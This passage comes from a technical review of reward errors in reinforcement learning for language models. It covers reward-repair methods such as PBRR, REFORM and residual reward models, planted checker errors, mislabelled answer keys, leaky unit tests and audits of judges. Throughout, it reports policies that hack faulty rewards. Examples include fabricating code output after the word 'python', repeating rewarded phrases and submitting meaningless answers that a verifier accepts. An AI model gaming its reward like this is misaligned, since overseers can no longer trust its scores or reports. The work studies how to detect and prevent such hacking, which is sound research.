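The penalty on correctly ranked pairs has a similar weakness. It treats a correct ranking as a sign that both rewards are accurate, but the reward model ranks C correctly below A and still overvalues it. The penalty on the pair A and C would therefore discourage lowering C's reward, even though the comparison with B is a reason to lower it.

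### Benchmarks and ablations

The benchmark has four tasks in which optimising the given reward leads to reward hacking.

| Task | Fault in the given reward | What the agent does | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | ignores the political cost of lockdowns | keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | puts treatment costs first | saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
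| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed | blocks the slip road so that nobody can merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with learning the whole reward from preferences, keeping the policy close to the reference policy, and other ways of learning a correction. After two rounds, PBRR outperformed every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in the traffic task. With nine runs per method, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round of each task except traffic.

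A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, because collecting so many from experts would have cost too much. PBRR also depends on a starting reward that contains some useful information. When the researchers started from a random reward in the tomato task, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance. The reference policy matters less, since a random one worked about as well as the usual one.

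Removing both penalties made training less stable and lowered performance in all four tasks. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. Without the penalties, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent went to the same three and neglected the rest.

When the researchers removed only the penalty that favours lowering rewards, performance fell in the pandemic and insulin tasks and did not change in the other two. It fell most in the insulin task, where the given reward undervalues good treatment because of its cost. The benefit of lowering rewards there therefore can't come only from correcting a reward that is too high everywhere. Lowering may instead help by keeping the agent from settling on the reference policy's behaviour. The researchers did not report a run that penalised changes to the other trajectory, and so favoured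 raising rewards, which would test the choice of direction more directly.

In one version of the tomato task, PBRR started from a reward that was too low in places, penalising visits to three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but it needed more preferences than with the usual, over-optimistic reward. In the insulin task, performance eventually declined when training on the repaired reward ran for much longer than it had during the repair. A learned correction is therefore reliable only for behaviour like that in the comparisons it was learned from.

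### A correction that favours neither direction

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Residual Reward Models*. They also add a learned correction to a given reward, but train it on the preference loss alone. The correction can raise or lower the reward by at most 1 at each step.

The method worked well on simulated robot tasks. When 10 per cent of the preference labels were wrong, a robot using it learned to press a button in 98.8 per cent of trials, compared with 16.0 per cent when it learned the whole reward from preferences. With 15 per cent wrong, the rates fell to 46.0 and 2.3 per cent. The robot could learn the task even when the sign of the given reward was reversed. In another test, five volunteers supplied 400 preferences, and the robot learned faster with the corrected reward than from preferences alone.

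The same approach did poorly on PBRR's benchmark, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their own implementation with a different training algorithm. In the tomato task, it compared the current policy's trajectories only with one another. All of them headed for the sprinkler, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes and the agent ignored the rest. Switching to PBRR's loss closed the gap only in the traffic task, so PBRR's success depends on which trajectories it compares as well as on its bias towards lowering rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the given rewards in the robot tasks already led the agent towards the true goal.

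### Which errors do the most harm

A theory by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, gives another reason to focus on scores that are too high. In its simplest form, there is one prompt and each response y has its own parameter, called a logit, whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability π(y). With exact gradients, the logit changes at the rate

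π(y) × A(y),

where A(y) is the advantage. A response that scores below the policy's starting average has a negative advantage, which stays negative as the average rises. Errors in such low scores therefore usually do little harm, unless the response is the best one.

Training raises the probability of a poor response that scores above average. If that response outscores the best one, the result can be reward hacking. Even if it scores lower, it can slow training when the policy starts out more likely to write it than the best response.

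This delay also occurs when the scores are correct. Suppose a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit grows at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, while the best response's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. If the designer cuts the mediocre response's reward to −1, that response's logit falls and the best response's logit grows at 0.020. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best response's initial probability approaches zero.

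The theory allows for a bonus when the reward model undervalues the best response. Under the theory, a mediocre response also need not cause a delay if it shares features with the best one, because learning one then helps with learning the other. Lowering the mediocre response's reward could then slow the learning of both.

Shang and colleagues tested the theory on language models in two ways. They first trained four small models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The usual measure of a reward model's accuracy counts every misranked pair. Their measure ignored a misranking if the worse response scored below the policy's average. It usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

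In the other experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, rewarding each with 0.5 could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both. In some cases, though, the 0.5 rewards taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Cutting the reward for responses that satisfy only one constraint can therefore speed up learning or prevent it.

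### Retraining on errors of both kinds

A designer can also look for a reward model's errors and retrain it, instead of adding a correction to its scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do this with a method called REFORM in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. To find false negatives (undervalued responses), REFORM takes the five most likely next tokens from a language model trained on human preferences and picks the one that most lowers the reward, with some allowance for fluency. To find false positives (overvalued responses), it takes the tokens from a model trained on reversed preferences and picks the one that most raises the reward.

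REFORM keeps a new good response only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a new poor one only if it scores above the original preferred response. In one published example, a garbled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored −1.21, while an answer that helped scored 2.08. The new pairs add about 10 per cent to the training set and need no new human labels.

On one safety dataset, the retrained model's accuracy was 67.0 per cent, compared with 68.8 for the original. With only 512 test pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The retrained model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspellings. It also gave fewer extremely low scores to rejected responses, many of which the original seemed to have marked down for superficial features.

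The search found fewer false positives than false negatives. With ten or more candidate tokens, it found more false positives, but the text was less readable. Training the existing reward model further on the new pairs alone cut its accuracy to 51.5 per cent, barely above chance. The repair worked only when Pathmanathan and Huang trained a new model on the old and new pairs together.

REFORM does not favour raising scores over lowering them. Its loss also depends only on differences between scores, but the original pairs help determine where each response should rank among the others.

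### From control tasks to language models

PBRR's comparisons would be easy to reproduce for a language model. The starting model could serve as the reference policy, and people could compare its response to each prompt with the trained model's, as judges already do to measure win rates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a KL penalty can work well for language models when the starting model is good enough, and they designed PBRR for tasks that lack a good enough starting policy.

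Errors may be harder to correct in text. Standing at the sprinkler is never useful, so lowering the reward there does no harm. But a confident tone may suit one answer and mislead in another, so g would have to assess each response in context, which is what the reward model is already meant to do. Unlike a program that labels pairs from the true reward, people may also favour confident answers, in which case their comparisons won't reveal the error.

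In control tasks, the given reward is usually a formula written by a designer, so human preferences add a new kind of information. A reward model, by contrast, has already learned from human preferences, and developers would normally use any new ones to retrain it. A separate correction would have to outperform a model retrained on the same data.

Neither Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues trained language models, and REFORM retrains the reward model without favouring either raising or lowering rewards. A direct test would fit three corrections to the same human comparisons, one that favours raising rewards, one that favours lowering them and one that favours neither, and train the same language model with each.

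## Experiments that plant or remove reward errors

Whether a designer should favour raising rewards or lowering them depends on how much harm undervaluing and overvaluing responses each do if left uncorrected. Researchers can't measure this in most training runs, because the true reward is unknown or several kinds of error occur together. Some therefore take a task that a program can grade exactly and make the grader err in a chosen way. Others repair faulty labels or tests and compare training before and after the repair.

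In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the response is right or wrong. A systematic error depends on the prompt or on a feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword, so the policy may learn to avoid or produce the error. The exploitable false positives that Gupta and Joshi describe are systematic errors that the policy may learn to produce.

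### A checker that errs on sums

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four responses per problem. A faulty checker supplied the reward, while an exact one recorded the true accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

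| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the formula mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
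| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the mean-field theory predicts, but the delay sometimes did harm within 500 steps. OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers, about twice the loss from random false positives at the same rate. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment, by contrast, false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J. Most responses were wrong in that experiment but soon right in this one, and false negatives shrink the signal more when most responses are right. Qwen, however, ended slightly lower with false positives than with false negatives.

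Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers containing the LaTeX code that opens a displayed equation, the policy stopped using that code and went on learning. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language detector classified as English. It rejected nearly all correct answers at first, but the few it accepted were enough for learning to begin. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the detector. Both then learned to solve the math problems, but later than with an exact checker.

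The policy can avoid these rejections only if it can still give a right answer without the feature that causes them. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, training gets no useful signal in that subject.

False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the policy soon produced almost nothing but near misses, and by about step 50 the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer. Almost all responses then earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because it taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

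### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

The two keywords had very different effects because the policy learned a different way of responding with each one. With "Certainly" as the trigger, it opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output. In one example, it answered about −33 for a sum that equals 79.637.

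Egashira and colleagues measure this association by the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the responses that contain t.

The true advantage is the advantage an exact checker would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. To test the importance of C(t), the researchers sampled 9,216 responses from untrained OLMo and listed three-word phrases that occurred in 5 to 15 per cent of them. They trained 51 models, each with a checker that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

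| Phrase | Starting frequency | C(t) | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive C(t) became more common along with correct reasoning. Accuracy then levelled off because wrong answers containing these phrases also earned full reward. Phrases with a negative C(t) caused a collapse if they were common at the start. In the "reason step by" run, for example, the policy ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Better responses displaced rarer phrases with a negative C(t), such as "let me verify", before training could reinforce them.

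The checker's starting error rate is therefore a poor predictor of final accuracy. The triggers "Let me verify" and "add the first" gave the checker similar error rates at first, but only "add the first" lowered final accuracy. A trigger does no harm if the policy never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so a checker that accepted the word trained it about as well as an exact checker did.

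The effect also depended on how often "python" was rewarded. When the word earned a reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the policy did not exploit the word, and the learning curve was close to the one with an exact checker. One likely reason is that a made-up answer containing "python" then earns 0.5 on average while a right answer always earns 1, so correct arithmetic earns more reward once the policy can do it reliably.

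The main patterns recurred in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they all come from one kind of sum, and Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers by hand.

### How often a trusted check has to run

A designer who can't run an exact checker at every step may be able to run one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating an exact checker with a faulty one. Where the faulty checker alone had led to a plateau, using the exact one at every tenth step mostly restored learning, with a delay. With "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check at every second step.

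In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so all its advantages were zero and the policy learned only from the steps with the exact checker. Those steps made the false positives harmless without removing them. Until the policy reaches that state, each step with the faulty checker still makes it more likely to produce the trigger. If the trigger comes with made-up answers, using the exact checker for one step in ten is not enough to undo the damage.

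### Flipping one response or the whole group

Random errors can also differ in structure. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 responses to each and the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They reversed the test results in several ways. In one version, a single random draw determined whether to reverse the results for all 16 responses. In another, each response had its own draw.

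With 10 per cent of results reversed, whole-group flips left the final score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Separate flips lowered it to 0.863, and flipping each test result separately lowered it to 0.852. GLM4-9B, a model from another family, also did worse with separate flips. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

GRPO's normalisation may explain this result. If all 16 responses in a group pass every test, flipping all their rewards makes every reward 0, so the advantages stay at zero and the flip does no harm. Flipping only one response's reward gives that response an advantage of about −3.8, so training strongly suppresses a correct program. In groups with mixed results, flipping every reward reverses every advantage, but most groups are unflipped and outweigh the flipped ones.

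Qwen's average over two late tests stayed within 1 point of clean training when up to 20 per cent of groups had all their rewards flipped, and within about 2 points at 30 per cent, but dropped steeply from 40 per cent. The interval around the 20 per cent result includes a loss of nearly 3 points, so Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general tolerance. Lv and colleagues also tested one of the milder forms of noise when they reversed all the rewards for a question together.

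Plesner and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. They warn that the results do not show that false positives are worse than false negatives, since swapping the two rates makes no difference when errors affect whole groups. In six of the ten swapped pairs, the run with more false positives scored lower, by up to 2.4 points, and in three it scored higher, by up to 2.6 points. Since each setting was usually run only once, these gaps indicate how much two runs can differ by chance.

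### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own mistakes

Errors in an answer key stay the same from one attempt to the next. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the case in which the key contains the model's own wrong answers. They began with the supposedly wrong labels on which Shao and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a random sample of 20, eight were right, some because the problem had several valid answers and others because the label was the official answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a second language model and manual checks to remove 16.4 per cent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

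The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these wrong labels than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. In Shao and colleagues' runs, the gap on MATH-500 had been 5 points. The wrong labels did no better than a reward for putting any answer in a box, so any gain from them may have come from learning the answer format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 at 100 per cent.

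The policy matched the wrong labels easily because they were answers it already tended to give. Its average training reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels. It also explored less and wrote shorter responses. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop.

The signal factor J, calculated for each problem separately, helps to explain the damage. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 20 per cent of the time and the wrong answer that the label marks as correct 30 per cent of the time. The checker rejects every right answer, so ρ− is 1. It accepts 30 of every 80 wrong answers, so ρ+ is 0.375 and J is −0.375. Training on this problem moves the policy away from the right answer. If half of the problems are like this and the other half have correct labels, J still averages about 0.31, which would indicate slow progress overall even though training on half of the problems moves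 the policy towards wrong answers.

Corrections based on error rates can't fix this. Zhu and Kang tested five improved algorithms, including Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which they gave the true error rate. With half of the labels wrong, all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data, and none clearly beat ordinary GRPO trained on the noisy data. The forward correction treats all accepted responses alike, so on a mislabelled problem the wrong answer still ranks above the right one.

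Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the original examples instead of the corrected ones made five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

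Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied persistent errors that do less damage. The Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used originally had about three tests each, and these tests accept some wrong programs. An extended set has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems with each set of tests, using five random seeds and 400 steps, and fixed the main analysis before seeing any results. Zhang then used the extended tests to grade both groups of models on 292 other problems.

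The leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the margin of 1.5 that Zhang set in advance. The margin is generous for this experiment, though, because both groups gained only about 2 points from training. A difference of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain.

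Some of the extra reward went to correct programs, because the extended tests wrongly reject some of them. Zhang audited all 2,821 recorded false positives and judged 47.6 per cent to be truly wrong, with an interval of 36 to 61 per cent.

The policy did not learn to produce more false positives, which stayed near 15 per cent of rewarded responses. Their share also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models, although only one of those tests was sensitive enough to be convincing. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy was not repeating one successful trick.

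Because the errors came from the starting model, Zhang could largely predict where they would occur. Before training, he drew 16 programs per problem and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. Replacing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the false positives. These results come from models of 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters writing short programs, and a stronger model on longer tasks might find a more general exploit.

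### Judges whose errors nobody planted

Open-ended tasks have no exact checker to corrupt, but researchers can swap one judge for another. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question had a weighted list of criteria (a rubric), and a language model judged whether the response met each criterion. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with three expensive models and used the same three models to grade the trained policies.

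Two ways of choosing a judge led to scores that were on average within 1 to 3 points of the best, while costing 98.8 to 99.7 per cent less than grading with the reference models. A judge's agreement with the reference models did not determine how good a policy it would produce. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had about the same agreement (an F1 score of 0.76), but Gemma produced one of the best policies, while Qwen3-8B made a policy trained from Qwen3-8B itself worse than before training. A judge that shares the policy's weaknesses may reward exactly the mistakes the policy tends to make, as the wrong labels did in Zhu and Kang's experiment, but the study did not test this.

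This comparison can't isolate the effect of false positives or false negatives, because the judges differ in many ways and even the reference models can err. It also had no controlled repeats, but it does show that an average error rate is a poor guide outside arithmetic too.

### How an imperfect verifier can be both good enough and destructive

Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflicting results to differences in the structure of the errors. Random flips mostly slow learning, while exploitable false positives can stop or reverse it. They class both leaky tests and wrong labels as errors that the policy cannot exploit. But the policy did collect reward for matching the wrong labels, although it had no single habit that earned reward on every problem. The effect of the errors also depends on whether the right answer still earns its reward.

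| Error | Right answer still rewarded? | One habit works on every problem? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" accepted | yes | yes, and it fits with correct work | plateau |
| "python" accepted | yes | yes, and it replaces correct work | collapse |
| Weak unit tests | yes | no | no measurable loss |
| Wrong labels from the model | no | no | loss grows with their share |

On this reading, false positives are not always worse than false negatives. A wrong label produces both errors, and in Zhu and Kang's experiment, rejecting the right answer probably mattered as much as accepting the wrong one. Huang and colleagues' comparison in video games was uneven, so it does not show whether false positives are always worse.

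A policy needs time and opportunity to exploit a reward error. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that planted eight biases in rubric judges. Policies found six after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two, so a short run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### A phrase bonus as a planted false positive

Egashira and colleagues' keyword checker gives a reward of 1 to every right answer, with or without the keyword, and to every wrong answer that contains it. This is equivalent to using an exact checker and adding a bonus of 1 for the keyword only to responses it rejects. Lv and colleagues' bonus for low-scored responses has the same form, but its maximum is 0.1 and it uses 40 phrases instead of one keyword. The keyword runs therefore test what such a bonus does when it is as large as the reward for a right answer.

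At that strength, rewarding even a phrase that goes with good reasoning is harmful. "To the result" had the highest conditional advantage of the four phrases, but rewarding it left accuracy far below that of clean training. A designer also can't tell from a phrase's meaning whether it goes with good answers. Responses containing "let me verify" were worse than average on these sums, although the phrase is similar to "let me check", which is on Lv and colleagues' list. Lv and colleagues chose their phrases by how often a well-trained model used them, which doesn't show whether the model's responses with those phrases were better than its responses without them. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a judge tended to approve responses with reasoning openers, and 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

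A bonus of 0.1 is much safer when the checker is exact, because a right answer still earns at least 0.9 more than a wrong one full of phrases. The "python" runs support this, since an average gain of 0.5 was too small for the policy to exploit. But GRPO can magnify a small bonus because it normalises rewards within each group of responses. If four responses are all wrong and one receives a bonus, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1. On problems that the policy can't yet solve, it would learn only to write the phrase. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't normalise within a group.

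A small error can also reverse the order of two responses more easily with a reward model than with an exact checker. If the reward model scores a good response 0.48 and a poor one 0.42, a phrase score of 0.7 raises the poor one to 0.49, above the good one.

Before adding a bonus, a designer could estimate each phrase's conditional advantage from a sample of responses graded by a trusted judge, then exclude phrases that tend to appear in poor answers. The designer would need to repeat the estimate during training, because a phrase that once accompanied careful reasoning can become padding once it is rewarded. Occasional training steps with the trusted judge and no bonus might also help, as they did with the faulty checkers, but Egashira and colleagues did not test this with a small bonus.

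Their runs with the formula mark are the corresponding test for a discount. The checker rejects right answers that lack the mark, which is the harshest possible discount for a missing surface feature. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, and OLMo's fell by 9 points, a much smaller loss than from any of the exploitable false positives. The mark earned no reward on a wrong answer, so the policy could gain from it only by also getting the sum right. The losses were also small because any answer can include the mark. A discount on something that good answers can't easily add or drop, such as their subject, would remove the signal for learning them. Because this checker never accepted a wrong answer, the runs measure how much a misplaced discount hurts accuracy, not how well a discount removes false positives.

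## Audits of how often reward models and verifiers err

Researchers who plant errors choose the error rates themselves, but a developer deciding between a bonus and a discount needs to know the error rates of the scorer already in use. A bonus helps only if that scorer undervalues many good responses, and a discount helps only if it overvalues many poor ones. Gupta and Joshi gathered such measurements in a synthesis of 58 studies that covers work up to September 2026. They found that the type of scorer is a poor guide to which error dominates, and that what the scorer checks and who built it matter more.

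Most of the synthesis's figures come from mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of tests can show whether a response is right. The synthesis leaves out most research on reward models trained on human preferences, so it gives few error rates for the open-ended requests on which Lv and colleagues tested their bonus.

### Learned reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the three reward models in the table. Gupta and Joshi report the other two results, which come from work by Cai and colleagues.

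| Scorer | Tested on | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | programming problems | 53% | 23.3% |
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |

At face value, AceMath-7B-RM needs a bonus and RM-Mistral-7B needs a discount, but these rates depend on how El Mansouri and colleagues measured them. The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in the mathematics and adding bugs to the programs. They counted a positive score as acceptance and a negative score as rejection.

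A policy's own mistakes may look different from a correct solution with a few numbers changed. In Tao and colleagues' test on real answers, AceMath-7B-RM mostly erred the other way, accepting nearly half of the wrong answers and rejecting only about 8 per cent of the right ones. A developer can also trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off, without changing the reward model.

Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers leaves the two error rates unbiased, but it can understate the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which grows as the policy gets fewer answers right. The small Qwen model that El Mansouri and colleagues trained with RM-Mistral-7B solved about 9 per cent of its programming problems. At that success rate, about seven in eight accepted programs would be wrong.

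The samples may also have been small. El Mansouri and colleagues calculate that 747 mathematics answers of each kind would put J within about 0.11 of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence. But one of their published rates is 32.35 per cent, which matches 33 out of 102 but no whole number out of 747. With 102 answers, the standard error of AceMath-7B-RM's 39.2 per cent would be nearly 5 points, still far too small to explain the difference from Tao and colleagues' result.

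### Rules mostly reject and judges mostly accept

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three common rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard, after confirming on 1,000 answers that it nearly always agreed with human annotators. More than 99 per cent of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they rejected 14 per cent of correct answers on average, and 22 per cent on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40 per cent of correct answers.

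Changing the checker's settings can fix some of these false negatives without a bonus. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four checker configurations on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of them, and the most lenient accepted 95.2 per cent. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the failures on answers in formats it was supposed to handle.

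Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers. The same audit found one that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Test suites for programs often have gaps too. In another study, an automated attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Language models then wrote extra tests to close the gaps, but 61.9 per cent of these tests rejected the correct patch.

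Language-model judges lean towards accepting responses and can be swayed by superficial features. Judges that write out their reasoning first are generally easier to mislead than those that output only a verdict, and larger judges are not reliably harder to mislead. Judges that grade against a rubric also lean towards acceptance. On science questions, one weak judge made 19.8 per cent false positives and 4.4 per cent false negatives, measured against a panel of stronger models.

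### Correct steps in wrong answers

A scorer that checks only the final answer also misjudges parts of a response. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, sampled 1,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B and had another language model judge each step. In responses with a wrong answer, 49.9 per cent of the steps were correct but would be penalised. In responses with a right answer, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong but would be rewarded, and half of these responses contained at least one wrong step.

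In their counts, about 51 per cent of all correct steps were in responses with a wrong answer, and about 18 per cent of all wrong steps were in responses with a right one. Treating these as false-negative and false-positive rates gives a J of about 0.32, so a reward for the final answer still favours correct steps on average, but only weakly.

The judge was instructed to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a step that followed logically from a mistake could count as correct. The 49.9 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how much of the reasoning was useful. Xie and colleagues report 89.3 per cent agreement with human annotators for a different judge, which scores rubric items during training.

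Even so, this is more direct evidence than the reversed-reward experiments that responses with wrong answers contain reasoning worth rewarding, as Lv and colleagues believe. But their phrase bonus rewards the whole response, including its wrong steps. Xie and colleagues instead scored individual steps against a rubric and applied each score only to the tokens in that step. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.57 points higher across six mathematics benchmarks with this method than with a single rubric score for the whole response.

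### Harder problems and stronger models

Error rates also change with the problems and the policy. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer more than 4,000 problems and judge one another's answers without an answer key. For each model and problem, they selected four right and four wrong answers where they could.

False negatives were concentrated on hard problems. GPT-4o rejected 49.0 per cent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent of those to the easiest quarter. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare answers, so their own mistakes can lead them to reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of the false negatives involved such a mistake. Errors on hard problems are especially harmful because they can leave a prompt with no training signal, as in Xu and colleagues' data.

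False positives depended more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 per cent of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, the fall mentioned earlier as a sign of drift. If it accepted 95 per cent of right answers from both, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Zhou and colleagues compared the models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference cannot be explained by the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models more often contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early and reason consistently from it.

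Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that one rule-based checker rejected more right answers from stronger reasoning models, because those models could solve problems with more complicated answers. As a policy improves, rewards from a rule-based checker may therefore need a larger bonus to make up for wrongly rejected answers, while rewards from a judge may need a larger discount.

All these comparisons use fixed sets of answers from finished models. They suggest how errors might change during training, but none tracks a single policy as it learns from the scorer's rewards.

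### Drift during training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a second model to recheck answers that a rule-based check had rejected. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the model's responses to 1,000 training problems.

Fine-tuning one of the second models to verify answers made it more accurate on fixed answers but less reliable in training. It recovered 62 per cent of wrongly rejected answers, up from 49, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But after about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply above GPT-4o's, because the policy had learned to submit meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. The policy's best average score was 55.6 per cent, compared with 57.3 for the version without fine-tuning and 55.0 for the rule alone.

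The rewards from the rule alone and from the verifier without fine-tuning stayed close to GPT-4o's. The reward from xVerify, a model that outputs only a verdict, differed from GPT-4o's by less than 0.004 throughout.

Gupta and Joshi cite other cases of drift in training runs. When a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from 39 to 65 per cent. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. In another run, which rewarded the policy's most frequent answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. False positives did not become more common in Zhang's runs with leaky tests, so drift is not inevitable. Gupta and Joshi still regard drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key.

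### What to measure before choosing a correction

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and that they report a trusted score alongside the training reward. A hypothetical audit of 1,000 responses at each point shows why researchers need all these figures.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
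| Right, accepted | 170 | 680 |
| Wrong, accepted | 30 | 120 |
| Right, rejected | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong, rejected | 760 | 190 |
| False-negative rate | 19% | 1% |
| False-positive rate | 4% | 39% |

Between the start and the end, J falls from 0.77 to 0.60, and the main error changes from false negatives to false positives. An audit of accepted responses alone would miss both changes, because 15 per cent of those responses are wrong at both points. A bonus chosen at the start to correct false negatives would have few left to correct by the end.

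Comparing average rewards can also mislead. With a share p of right responses, the training reward exceeds the trusted score by

(1 − p)ρ+ − pρ−.

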